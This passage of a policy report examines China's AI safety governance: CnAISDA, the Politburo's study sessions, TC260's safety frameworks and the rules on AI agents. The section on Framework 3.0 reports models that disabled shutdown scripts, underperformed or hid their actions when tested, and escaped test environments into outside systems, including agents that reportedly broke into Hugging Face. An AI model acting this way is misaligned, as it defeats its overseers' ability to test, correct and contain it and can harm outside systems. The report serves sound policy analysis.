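- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two research bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT, which studies information and communications technology, and CCID, a centre for industrial development

The institute is a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between the rival institutes. The last member on the list surprised Singer and colleagues because it had done little on AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry.

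The institute's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of its launch text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version asks only for early warning of such systems. Setting a threshold would require someone to state how much danger is unacceptable. The difference may be a translator's choice, but it made the promise to foreign readers slightly more specific.

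### What it has done since

CnAISDA cannot regulate companies or require them to hand over models. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its address and phone number were at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three authors, found little change later that year, except that an official from the state planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed it.

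CnAISDA's members do more than the association itself. In December 2024, before the association launched, an industry alliance linked to CAICT persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign voluntary safety commitments modelled on international ones. CnAISDA reissued a slightly expanded version at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, this time without DeepSeek. Three other Chinese companies had signed the international commitments, but AI Frontiers reported that none had fulfilled them. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk tests of Chinese and foreign models, using software from the British institute.

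*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes a closed workshop that CnAISDA held in Shanghai on July 18, 2026, for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of risk. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a scheme for grading how well organisations manage AI safety. The announcement described CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes. CnAISDA's members also take part in such exchanges under their own names. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety, lists a CAICT researcher alongside people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the South Korean safety institute.

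Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, sees a maturing network in which Shanghai builds the tests and Beijing works out which risks to test for. He thinks that foreigners who ask where China's safety institute is may therefore be asking the wrong question. The leading figures also work through organisations other than CnAISDA. In 2025 Zeng helped to launch an international research network, AIR Net (2025), with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

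### Two readings of the same institute

Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They believe the founders' fear of catastrophe is genuine. But they judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and they call the association a "passport" to them. The immediate priority of China's leaders was economic growth, and an association without testing powers let China join the discussions without burdening its own developers.

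The authors infer the government's motive largely from how CnAISDA is built, and they qualify the inference with "likely". Leaders who worried about catastrophe but did not yet know what to do might also have started with a cheap network of experts. But they would have had reason to give it a few staff by the end of the year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, is more hopeful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), first published in April, collects statements by Chinese officials and experts as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". It includes Yao's warning that intelligent enough models "will deceive people" and a vice premier's comparison of reckless competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious but ignored danger. In July MIRI added a speech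 by Xi, and in October it added a passage on self-improving AI from TC260's latest safety framework and corrected the date of CnAISDA's founding, which earlier versions gave as June 2025.

MIRI's memo is a list of quotations and does not examine what officials did afterwards. Nearly all the official statements in the April version come from diplomacy or international conferences. The one exception is the Party's 2024 call for supervision of AI *anquan*, which the later versions leave out. The list is therefore good evidence that China would talk about an agreement, which is the point that matters most to MIRI. But a government that mainly wanted to be included in international discussions would say much the same things, so the list cannot refute the Carnegie study.

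### Looking for signs of influence

If the scientists have influenced policy, it should show in official wording, appointments, budgets or binding rules, and wording is the easiest to trace. In September 2021 the science ministry's committee under Xue wrote that AI must always be under human control. Two years later Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same words, and Sheehan reads the similarity as an echo of the committee's text. Xi repeated the wording in Shanghai in July 2026, when he also called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

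This is the best evidence that an expert text influenced China's top leader. But the phrase is general enough that Xi's drafters could have found it elsewhere, and both times he was addressing the world as well as Chinese officials. Other resemblances are weaker evidence. CnAISDA's launch text called for early warning of catastrophic AI risks two months before the Politburo called for a risk-warning system, but Party security doctrine had long demanded early warning of every kind of danger.

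Some of the Party's own scholars also now write about AI in terms of catastrophe. In 2025 Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, published a paper on how to prevent AI's "Chernobyl accident". A student's paper is not an official Party position, but it suggests that the subject is acceptable at the school.

Appointments are a weaker sign, because most of the experts earned their important posts through scientific or policy work, and Gao and Xue had theirs before the government spoke of catastrophic AI risk. The letter from Xi and the committee seats do show that public warnings have not ruined the experts' standing. This matters because Ma Yinchu lost his post after he called for birth control, but it is still weak evidence.

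The known facts about budgets suggest that the scientists have had little influence on spending. CnAISDA had no money of its own in 2025, and its July 2026 announcement mentions none. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does have resources for safety research, but it also builds models. Sheehan found in 2024 that the leading companies published relatively little safety research, and Graylin's account suggests that they have not come close to spending a third of their research budgets on it.

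No binding Chinese rule can be traced to the warnings about catastrophe. CnAISDA's founders might still get one, more slowly, if regulators turned their members' tests into requirements. The Shanghai laboratory already has much of the skill this would take, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand a competitor's model before release, or that its findings affect whether the CAC approves a model.

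## What the Politburo's study sessions on AI show

The Politburo's collective study sessions each take up part of an afternoon and cover one subject, usually with a lecture by an expert followed by a speech by Xi. Two have been about AI, on October 31, 2018, and April 25, 2025. They are the best-documented cases of AI scientists speaking directly to China's top leaders. In 2025 Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented", which some specialists took as a sign that China's leaders were listening to the scientists' warnings. But most of his speech was about closing China's technological gaps and putting AI to use.

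### How a session works

Hu Jintao introduced the sessions in their present form soon after he became Party leader in 2002. An anonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, written just after the 2025 session, describes the preparations. Each session covers a topic that the general secretary considers a priority. Party staff choose a lecturer and work with them until the lecture suits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said that this had taken more than three months. A session lasts about two hours and can have as many as three dress rehearsals.

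Study sessions typically follow a full Politburo meeting, according to the Georgetown University translators of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Party's list of Politburo meetings shows that the Politburo had met to discuss the economy on the day of the 2025 AI session. After a session, Xinhua publishes a summary of Xi's speech. Xinhua also names the lecturer and mentions that they made suggestions, but publishes neither the lecture nor the suggestions. Outsiders therefore learn what Xi wanted officials and the public to hear, but almost nothing about what the expert told him.

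Analysts disagree about what the sessions are for. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, thinks they let experts inform the leaders and let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. ChinaTalk emphasizes the teaching less and says a session usually settles and broadcasts views the leader already holds. It says staff pick a lecturer who will deliver what Xi expects. Zeng Guang's lecture during the SARS epidemic fits ChinaTalk's description because it supported a decision already made.

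The process could still help a scientist who wants to give a warning, because officials who spend three months on a lecture about AI have to learn about the subject, and the lecturer may influence what they draft for Xi. But the staff would have to approve the warning first, and they have little reason to let a professor surprise the Politburo.

Policy sometimes follows a study session. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, for example, quoted Xi's remarks at a session held two years earlier. A session on military governance in July 2023 came a few months before the Party removed nine generals, though investigators may well have already been working on those cases.

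### What the leaders chose to study

The official list of sessions on the *People's Daily* website runs from October 2022 to April 2026 and skips number 13. The latest known session took place on July 30, 2026, and Xinhua's Chinese report numbers it the 27th. Party media never reported the 26th, as Epoch Times' *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026) ("The Politburo's 26th Study Session Kept Secret") pointed out. That newspaper is fiercely hostile to the Party, but the official numbering has the same gap. This leaves 25 sessions with known topics:

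| Subject | Sessions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | The development and supervision of AI |
| Other science and technology | 3 | Basic research; new energy technology; future industries |
| Security, the military and disasters | 5 | Military governance; border, coastal and air defence; public security; natural disasters; military modernisation |
| The Party and its doctrine | 5 | The 2022 Party congress; Xi's political thought; Marxism; Party discipline (two sessions) |
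| Culture, identity and online content | 5 | Ethnic unity; culture; the history of frontier rule; religion; online content |
| The economy, law and education | 6 | Growth strategy (two sessions); world trade rules; law in foreign affairs; education; jobs |
| Unknown | 2 | – |

The groups overlap. The energy session also covered energy security, and governing border regions partly concerns security, so the security group could include as many as seven sessions. However the sessions are grouped, the leaders devoted far more of them to the Party itself and to what Chinese people believe, read and identify with than to AI.

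Anniversaries explain part of this difference. Three of the five Party sessions took place in the last days of June, just before the Party's anniversary on July 1, and three of the five security sessions came shortly before Army Day on August 1. Leaders may choose such topics as much out of habit as out of worry. AI's one session in under four years is also normal for a single policy field, since jobs and education received one each. The count is stronger evidence that AI is among the leaders' main concerns than that they neglect it.

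The Politburo's study sessions since April 2025 give some idea of which aspect of AI concerns its members. In November 2025 it studied "online ecosystem" governance, the official term for cleaning up what people see and post on the internet. That whole session was about content control, whereas an earlier one had covered the risks of AI along with chips, data and industrial policy.

The January 2026 session was on future industries. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) describes a speech by Xi about using China's comparative advantages to achieve breakthroughs. Xi tied these industries to "seizing the commanding heights" of technology, according to the Chinese text in a newsletter of the Fujian University of Technology (2026). The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, a founding member of CnAISDA, so one of the association's members had a chance to address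 the Politburo, but on a subject chosen for its promise of growth.

The April 2026 session was about preventing and responding to natural disasters, according to CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). An official from the emergency ministry's disaster research institute gave the lecture. China's leaders do set time aside for catastrophes, at least for kinds that have killed many Chinese people before.

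The lecturers are now usually insiders. People from the military or from Party and state bodies, including state research institutes, lectured at 13 of the 21 sessions with a known lecturer. People from universities, including Zheng Nanning, who spoke on AI, lectured at the other eight.

### From Gao Wen to Zheng Nanning

The 2018 session came a year after the State Council's national AI plan, and ChinaTalk presumes the session was meant to clarify how officials should carry out the plan. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world with its models, and the United States had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced chips.

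| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Purpose | "Healthy development" of AI, with research directed at the country's needs | Self-reliance in chips and software, and wide use of AI in industry |
| Risk language | Potential risks; AI must be safe, reliable and controllable | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; the same three adjectives |
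| Measures against risk | Study and prevent risks; develop laws and ethical rules | Speed up laws, standards and ethical rules; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Little | AI as an "international public good"; help for poorer countries |

DeepSeek's success probably explains the date of the 2025 session. Its best-known models appeared in December 2024 and January 2025, and ChinaTalk observes that a few months of preparation starting in January would put the session in April. If so, a Chinese company's success was enough to make the leaders take up AI again, even without a warning from scientists.

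The Politburo did not hurry to hold either session. The 2025 session took place 29 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2018 session came 31 months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The CAC did not wait for the Politburo to study generative AI before moving to control its content. It published draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT appeared.

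Zheng was a safe choice of lecturer. He and his former adviser founded an AI institute at his university in 1986, and he later started a well-known competition for self-driving vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. His main field is computer vision. He has called AI a double-edged sword, and ChinaTalk finds it encouraging that both of the Politburo's AI lecturers have talked about the technology's dangers. This is weak evidence, because Gao's paper on AGI came after his lecture and nobody outside the room knows whether Zheng discussed the dangers in his.

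### "Unprecedented risks and challenges"

Xinhua devoted six paragraphs to Xi's 2025 speech, one of them on risk. It comes fifth, after paragraphs on AI's strategic importance, research and chips, industry and data, and government support. Xi began it by saying that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development as well as unprecedented risks, but he did not say what the risks were. His wording gives opportunity and danger equal weight, much like the formula about coordinating development and security.

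Xi then asked officials to follow trends in AI development and to speed up work on laws, policies, standards and ethical rules. He also called for three connected systems. Technical monitoring would detect dangerous behaviour or misuse, early warning would alert the authorities, and emergency response would contain the damage. Together, they would resemble China's disease reporting network, with AI developers in the place of hospitals.

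This is the language of disaster management. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, find similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics guidelines and in the national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. Such systems help only if there is time to act after a warning, and they do little to prevent the danger. Xi did not propose that developers prove a model safe before they train or use it, or say who would do the monitoring or what result should set off an alarm.

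The word "controllable" was as ambiguous as it had been in earlier official statements. In the paragraph on chips, Xi used a related phrase, "autonomously controllable", to describe hardware and software whose supply foreigners cannot cut off.

### How much was new?

Specialists in DigiChina's forum drew different conclusions from the same text. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to that time. He thought the concrete instructions signalled "imminent regulatory action" and suggested that CnAISDA was gaining influence.

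Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. Xi did not mention large language models, AI agents or AGI, and the lecturer was an "old-school" researcher from outside the booming fields. She acknowledged that the leaders might have preferred not to draw attention to newer issues. That is quite likely, because Xi had mentioned generative AI by name six months earlier. According to a collection of his remarks on a Party propaganda department website, he told officials at the October 2024 session on culture to coordinate development and security in dealing with generative AI.

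Wagner and Zhou took a position between these two. They noted that the leaders had not called AI risks unprecedented before, and that the speech gave safety a paragraph when such documents usually give it a sentence or two. But they thought the speech added weight to existing policy without changing its direction. They doubted it would much change the pace of work at standard-setting agencies, which already had detailed work plans. They considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the risks of the most advanced models.

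Later events best support Wagner and Zhou. By the end of October 2025, TC260 had issued its voluntary guidelines on AI emergencies and lawmakers had added general language on AI risks to the Cybersecurity Law, so Singer was right to expect official texts soon. But agencies might have produced both without the session.

Triolo and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, paid more attention to the rest of the speech. Loke concluded that China hopes to compete with the United States by adopting AI widely instead of racing to AGI. Triolo thought the leaders saw falling behind in AI as close to an existential threat, and read the call for home-grown chips as a direct response to American controls. On Triolo's reading, the Politburo worried most in April 2025 about having too little advanced AI, a danger much like the one the four scientists described to Deng in 1986.

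Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expects Chinese policymakers to tolerate and even promote AGI, provided it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She disputes the idea that the Party will hold AGI back because it would object to a machine it could not control. If she is right, concern for regime security gives less protection against loss of control than one might hope. A government that expects to keep control of AGI will not stop developing it for fear of losing control, and it may not discover in time that it was wrong.

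The specialists also disagree about whether Xi borrowed from the scientists. He called AI a potential "international public good" for humanity, and Singer traces the phrase to a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk considers some influence plausible but notes that Xi used the phrase differently. The scientists had argued that AI safety is a public good, because every country benefits when any country makes AI less dangerous. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, which China offers to share with poorer countries.

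### The statements of 2023 and 2026

The clearest official link between AI and political security predates the 2025 session. On May 30, 2023, Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), citing Xinhua's account, reported that the commission's members discussed the need to safeguard political security and to improve "the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Both aims appear in one sentence. The meeting came seven weeks after the CAC published its draft rules on chatbots, and the pairing of AI with internet data suggests that the commission was thinking more about information than about AI escaping human control.

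When Xi told the commission at that meeting to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", he was speaking about national security in general. An American nonprofit published its statement on the risk of human extinction from AI the same day, probably too late for the commission to have been responding to it.

Xi was more specific in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, when he said AI should be a tool that people can trust and must always remain under human control. "Under human control" is less ambiguous than "controllable", because the demand applies whichever country made the chips. Xi repeated the list from April 2025 (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) and added a warning against misuse. He also distinguished risks that arise within AI itself from risks that follow from its effects.

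In the next sentence, he asked other countries to oppose stretching the concept of "national security" in AI and placing one's own security above that of others. He presumably meant American restrictions on chips and Chinese companies. He combined the demand for human control with a complaint about foreign restrictions in one appeal to an international audience, which fits the view that talk of AI safety serves China's standing abroad.

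But the passage also reached readers in China. Five days later the propaganda department published it on its website, directly below the risk passage from the 2025 study session, as study material for Party members. Party media routinely reprint Xi's speeches, so this is modest evidence. Still, it means a provincial official could quote Xi on keeping AI under human control when asking for a budget or a rule.

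The three statements don't show that Xi moved from one worry to the next. A security commission, a Politburo session on technology and an international conference call for different language, and he could have held all of these concerns since 2023.

### The meetings of July 30, 2026

Thirteen days after the Shanghai speech, the Politburo met to plan economic policy for the second half of the year. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, AI appears in one sentence, in a paragraph on consumer demand and industry. The Politburo called for further work on "AI Plus", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, then for new forms of an "intelligent economy", and last for a better system of AI governance.

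The same report has a separate paragraph on safety, in which the leaders dealt with the property market, local government debt, weak banks and the stock market. They also demanded action on serious accidents, unsafe reservoirs, river dykes, landslides and flooding in low-lying parts of cities. AI is not on this list, but an economic meeting is unlikely to discuss machines escaping human control, and officials could treat AI risk as part of governance. Still, nearly everything on the list has already caused deaths or financial losses in China, while AI has yet to cause a comparable disaster there.

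That afternoon the Politburo held its study session on military modernisation. Xi called for the military to make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also stressed the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, and the Chinese report adds his demand that the gun must always obey the Party. Neither published version includes any comment by Xi on how commanders would keep control of the new weapons.

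## How "loss of control" entered official AI safety documents

Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control does not bind companies unless agencies turn it into rules. Since 2021 official bodies have written about human control of AI in ethical norms, guidelines on AI agents and three versions of a national safety framework. In the latest version, from September 2026, the standards committee TC260 describes models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down. But China still does not require developers to test their models for such behaviour.

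### The official texts and their legal force

| Date | Text and issuer | What it contains on control of AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms, the science ministry's expert committee | AI must always be under human control, and people may stop a system at any time | Advice |
| July 2024 | Reform decision, the Party's Central Committee | China should set up a system to supervise AI *anquan* | Instruction to officials |
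| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, TC260 | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Advice |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan, Central Committee and State Council | AI *anquan* incidents are on a list of dangers to monitor | Instruction to officials |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0, TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | A sudden "leap" in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | Advice |
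| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law, the legislature | The state will strengthen monitoring, assessment and oversight of AI risks | Law, but with no specific new duty for developers |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, the legislature | AI is a frontier technology meant to support growth | Instruction to officials |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents, the CAC and other agencies | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | Guidance for developers |
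| September 2026 | Framework 3.0, TC260 | AI has begun to improve itself and may outrun human control | Advice |

The most powerful bodies have written the least about loss of control, and nearly all the detail comes from TC260, whose frameworks are only advisory. The Central Committee gave AI *anquan* one clause in its 2024 decision. The legislature added a general passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which also commits the state to supporting AI research. In its October 2025 proposals for the Five-Year Plan, the Party listed AI with biology, nuclear technology and space among the new fields in which China should build up its national security capabilities.

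The emergency plan is the hardest of these texts to interpret. Zhang and colleagues point out that it lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But the same list includes data security, and most data breaches kill nobody. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, the officials who drafted the plan may have had in mind anything from a leak of personal data to a runaway model.

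TC260 was more specific in its September 2025 emergency guidelines. It sorted incidents into ten types, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, and advised companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

"Loss of control" (*shikong*) is also ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese it can mean that something no longer works as intended, or that people can no longer direct it. A delivery robot that drives into a wall is out of control only in the first sense, because people can still switch it off. The agent guidelines mention "operational loss of control" together with data poisoning and system vulnerabilities,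 so they may well mean ordinary malfunctions. TC260's picture of an AI that copies itself and competes with humans clearly goes beyond malfunction. Counting how often the term appears in official texts would therefore exaggerate official concern about catastrophe.

### Framework 2.0

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024, to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's English text (2024). It was the first Chinese framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Gao Wen and his colleagues had published a similar warning three years earlier.

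Version 2.0 followed a year later. The CAC guided the work, and the contributors included major laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Version 2.0 sorts nearly thirty risks into three groups. Inherent risks, such as a model's tendency to invent facts, come from the technology itself. Application risks arise when people use AI, for example to make deepfakes or look for weapons knowledge. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, from lost jobs to an AI that escapes human control.

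According to the passage on weapons, developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, as China Daily reported. Extremists could then obtain this knowledge, particularly through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives AI models knowledge with military uses.

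To counter this, TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data. That would limit what a model learns in training, but would not stop a system from looking up the same documents later. TC260 also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It recommended stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such an assessment does little to stop a criminal from deliberately removing a sound model's safeguards.

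The loss-of-control scenario also changed in version 2.0, where AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. If AI improves gradually, regulators can test each model and tighten the rules as the results get worse, but reassuring results from earlier models would be of little use after a sudden leap.

TC260 responded to this danger with a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and a few technical measures. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. These precautions are sensible for a faulty system but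 would be much less useful against the AI in TC260's scenario, which could already have copied itself to computers the developer cannot reach.

Version 2.0 also introduced a method for grading risks based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sector regulators are supposed to adapt the method to their own fields, and ten days after the release TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for it. Scale of use is a good guide to most harms but not to loss of control, so a chatbot with a hundred million users could receive a higher risk grade than a far more capable model that only its developer's staff can use.

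### Who the frameworks are for

The first two versions came with official English translations, which suggests that China also wanted foreigners to read them. Sheehan and Singer still think the main audience for version 2.0 was domestic. The CAC had it released during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Geopolitechs suggests a bureaucratic motive. TC260's yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence while it takes its time issuing new binding rules after its measures on generative AI.

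Diplomats have also cited the frameworks. The day after TC260 published version 3.0, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, mentioned the new framework but did not assess the risk, TMTPost reported.

Sheehan and Singer see three fears behind version 2.0: losing control of information, social and economic disruption, and an AI that escapes human control "and therefore the party's". If China's leaders see the last danger this way, regime security gives them a reason to take it seriously. But the phrase about the party is Sheehan and Singer's own, and TC260 justified its principle by the danger to humanity. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, did the same in a commentary on version 2.0, writing that it guards against runaway risks to human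 survival.

### Political content still comes first

Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain at the forefront of Chinese AI policy, and the standards work that followed the first framework supports them. In January 2025, four months after the framework's release, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put it into practice. By October 2025, the standards in effect from that list included rules on labelling AI-generated content, but none of those Sheehan and Singer mention concerned weapons or loss of control. Content standards moved faster partly because the agencies had known for years how to regulate content, while methods for testing dangerous capabilities were still immature everywhere. The choice of what to develop first was also political.

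A November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Loss of control over AGI received a "medium-low" priority because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots, which are less severe but much more likely, ranked slightly higher.

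CAICT also noticed that foreign safety tests focus more on the dangers of the most advanced models, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

The framework itself gives even more prominence to growth than to content. In the opening principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development "the first priority", although it also says that development and security are equally important. It lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. TC260 therefore treats both a shortage of computing power and a model that deceives its testers as problems of *anquan*.

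### What changed in September 2026

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI's ability to improve itself as a trend that has already appeared. It says officials and developers should watch whether the speed and direction of progress exceed what people can foresee and control. The two earlier versions presented loss of control as something that might happen one day.

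The new version also has a section on models that break rules to complete a task. They may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, hide what they can do or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- Models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script so that they could go on working.
- Models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
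- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems.

TC260 names no companies, but the last item resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

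These reports cast doubt on measures from version 2.0 such as the one-click stop, because models have disabled shutdown scripts. They also confirm a point Gao's 2021 paper made that good behaviour in tests may not show what a model will do later. TC260 cites the incidents, rather than any scientist, as its evidence. Experts had warned about this for years, but reports about actual models may have done more to get the warning into an official text.

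Other passages are closer to Xi's speeches. TC260 repeats his demand for human control and the list of measures from the 2025 Politburo session. It also proposes research on shared international principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and it names risks to human survival alongside risks to national security as dangers that require timely action. However, none of these passages specifies which result should stop a developer from releasing a system.

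Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ["AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again"], 2026). Chinese developers depend on the CAC's approval to launch their chatbots, so they may take its advice more seriously than its voluntary status suggests. This pressure leaves few public traces, and outsiders cannot easily tell how strong it is.

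Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 Focuses On"). If China lacks regular tests even for these, it is probably further from a reliable test of whether a model would escape its developer's control.

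### AI agents

Regulators moved faster when an AI product began causing problems in Chinese offices. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular with Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on a user's behalf, such as by reading email and changing files. In February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that OpenClaw might carry out unauthorised operations because of misleading instructions, bad settings or a malicious takeover. In March, the national computer emergency centre added that it could misinterpret a user's instructions and delete email or important business data.

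Central regulators then restricted OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The state owns or runs these organisations, so it could do this without a new law. Most private companies could presumably keep using the software.

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour. The agencies also said that users should keep final authority over an agent's autonomous decisions. However, people use agents partly to avoid checking every step, so an agent that asked for approval each time would be safer but much less useful.

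The guidelines came about three months after the first official warning about OpenClaw. Regulators may already have been preparing them, but many Chinese AI rules have emerged in a similar way, with officials adapting what they already had after a visible product created a problem. TC260 has since added a framework for managing agent risks as an appendix to version 3.0.

### Tests that regulators could already require

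The most detailed proposal for turning the advice into obligations is a paper by Zhang and colleagues, first released in October 2025. It recommends that China require the developers of its most advanced models to adopt "frontier safety policies". In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities, explains how it will test for them and commits in advance to safeguards if a model has them. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that gives untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon until it has found a way to block that help.

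Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators could build this into three parts of the existing system:

| Existing power or rule | What regulators could add |
|---|---|
| The CAC registers public chatbots only after a security assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities as a condition of registration |
| The 2025 national standard requires documents on training data and plans for monitoring and emergencies | A frontier safety policy among the required documents |
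| The Emergency Response Law has phases for preparation and early warning | Danger thresholds, regular tests and a direct channel from developers to the authorities |

The CAC therefore has much of what it would need, but it lacks agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, defined results that would trigger action, and safeguards that a developer must have ready before a model reaches those results. Zhang and colleagues compare the missing measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and much of emergency planning to a fire escape.

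Regulators could build on a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross. One red line concerns AI that makes it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Regulators could require all developers of advanced models to run the laboratory's tests and report the results. California offers a precedent, as its law has required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks since January 2026.

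The proposal relies on registration, so it does not by itself cover models that a company uses only internally. Safety policies could cover them, but the CAC would first need a way to learn they exist. Zhang and colleagues also accept that companies auditing themselves may underreport, and that tests miss dangers nobody has anticipated.

Regulators also cannot rely on voluntary promises. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because it did not want to stop while its competitors continued. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make such policies compulsory. A Chinese official could instead conclude that pausing is too great a disadvantage even for a company known for its concern about safety.

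### What developers disclose

Chinese developers have published little about catastrophic risk. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen of them and found that only three had released the results of risk evaluations. Chinese developers have also published few plans for what they would do if a test went badly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the American evaluator METR updated in December 2025, lists twelve developers with a frontier safety policy. None is Chinese, although the list includes companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

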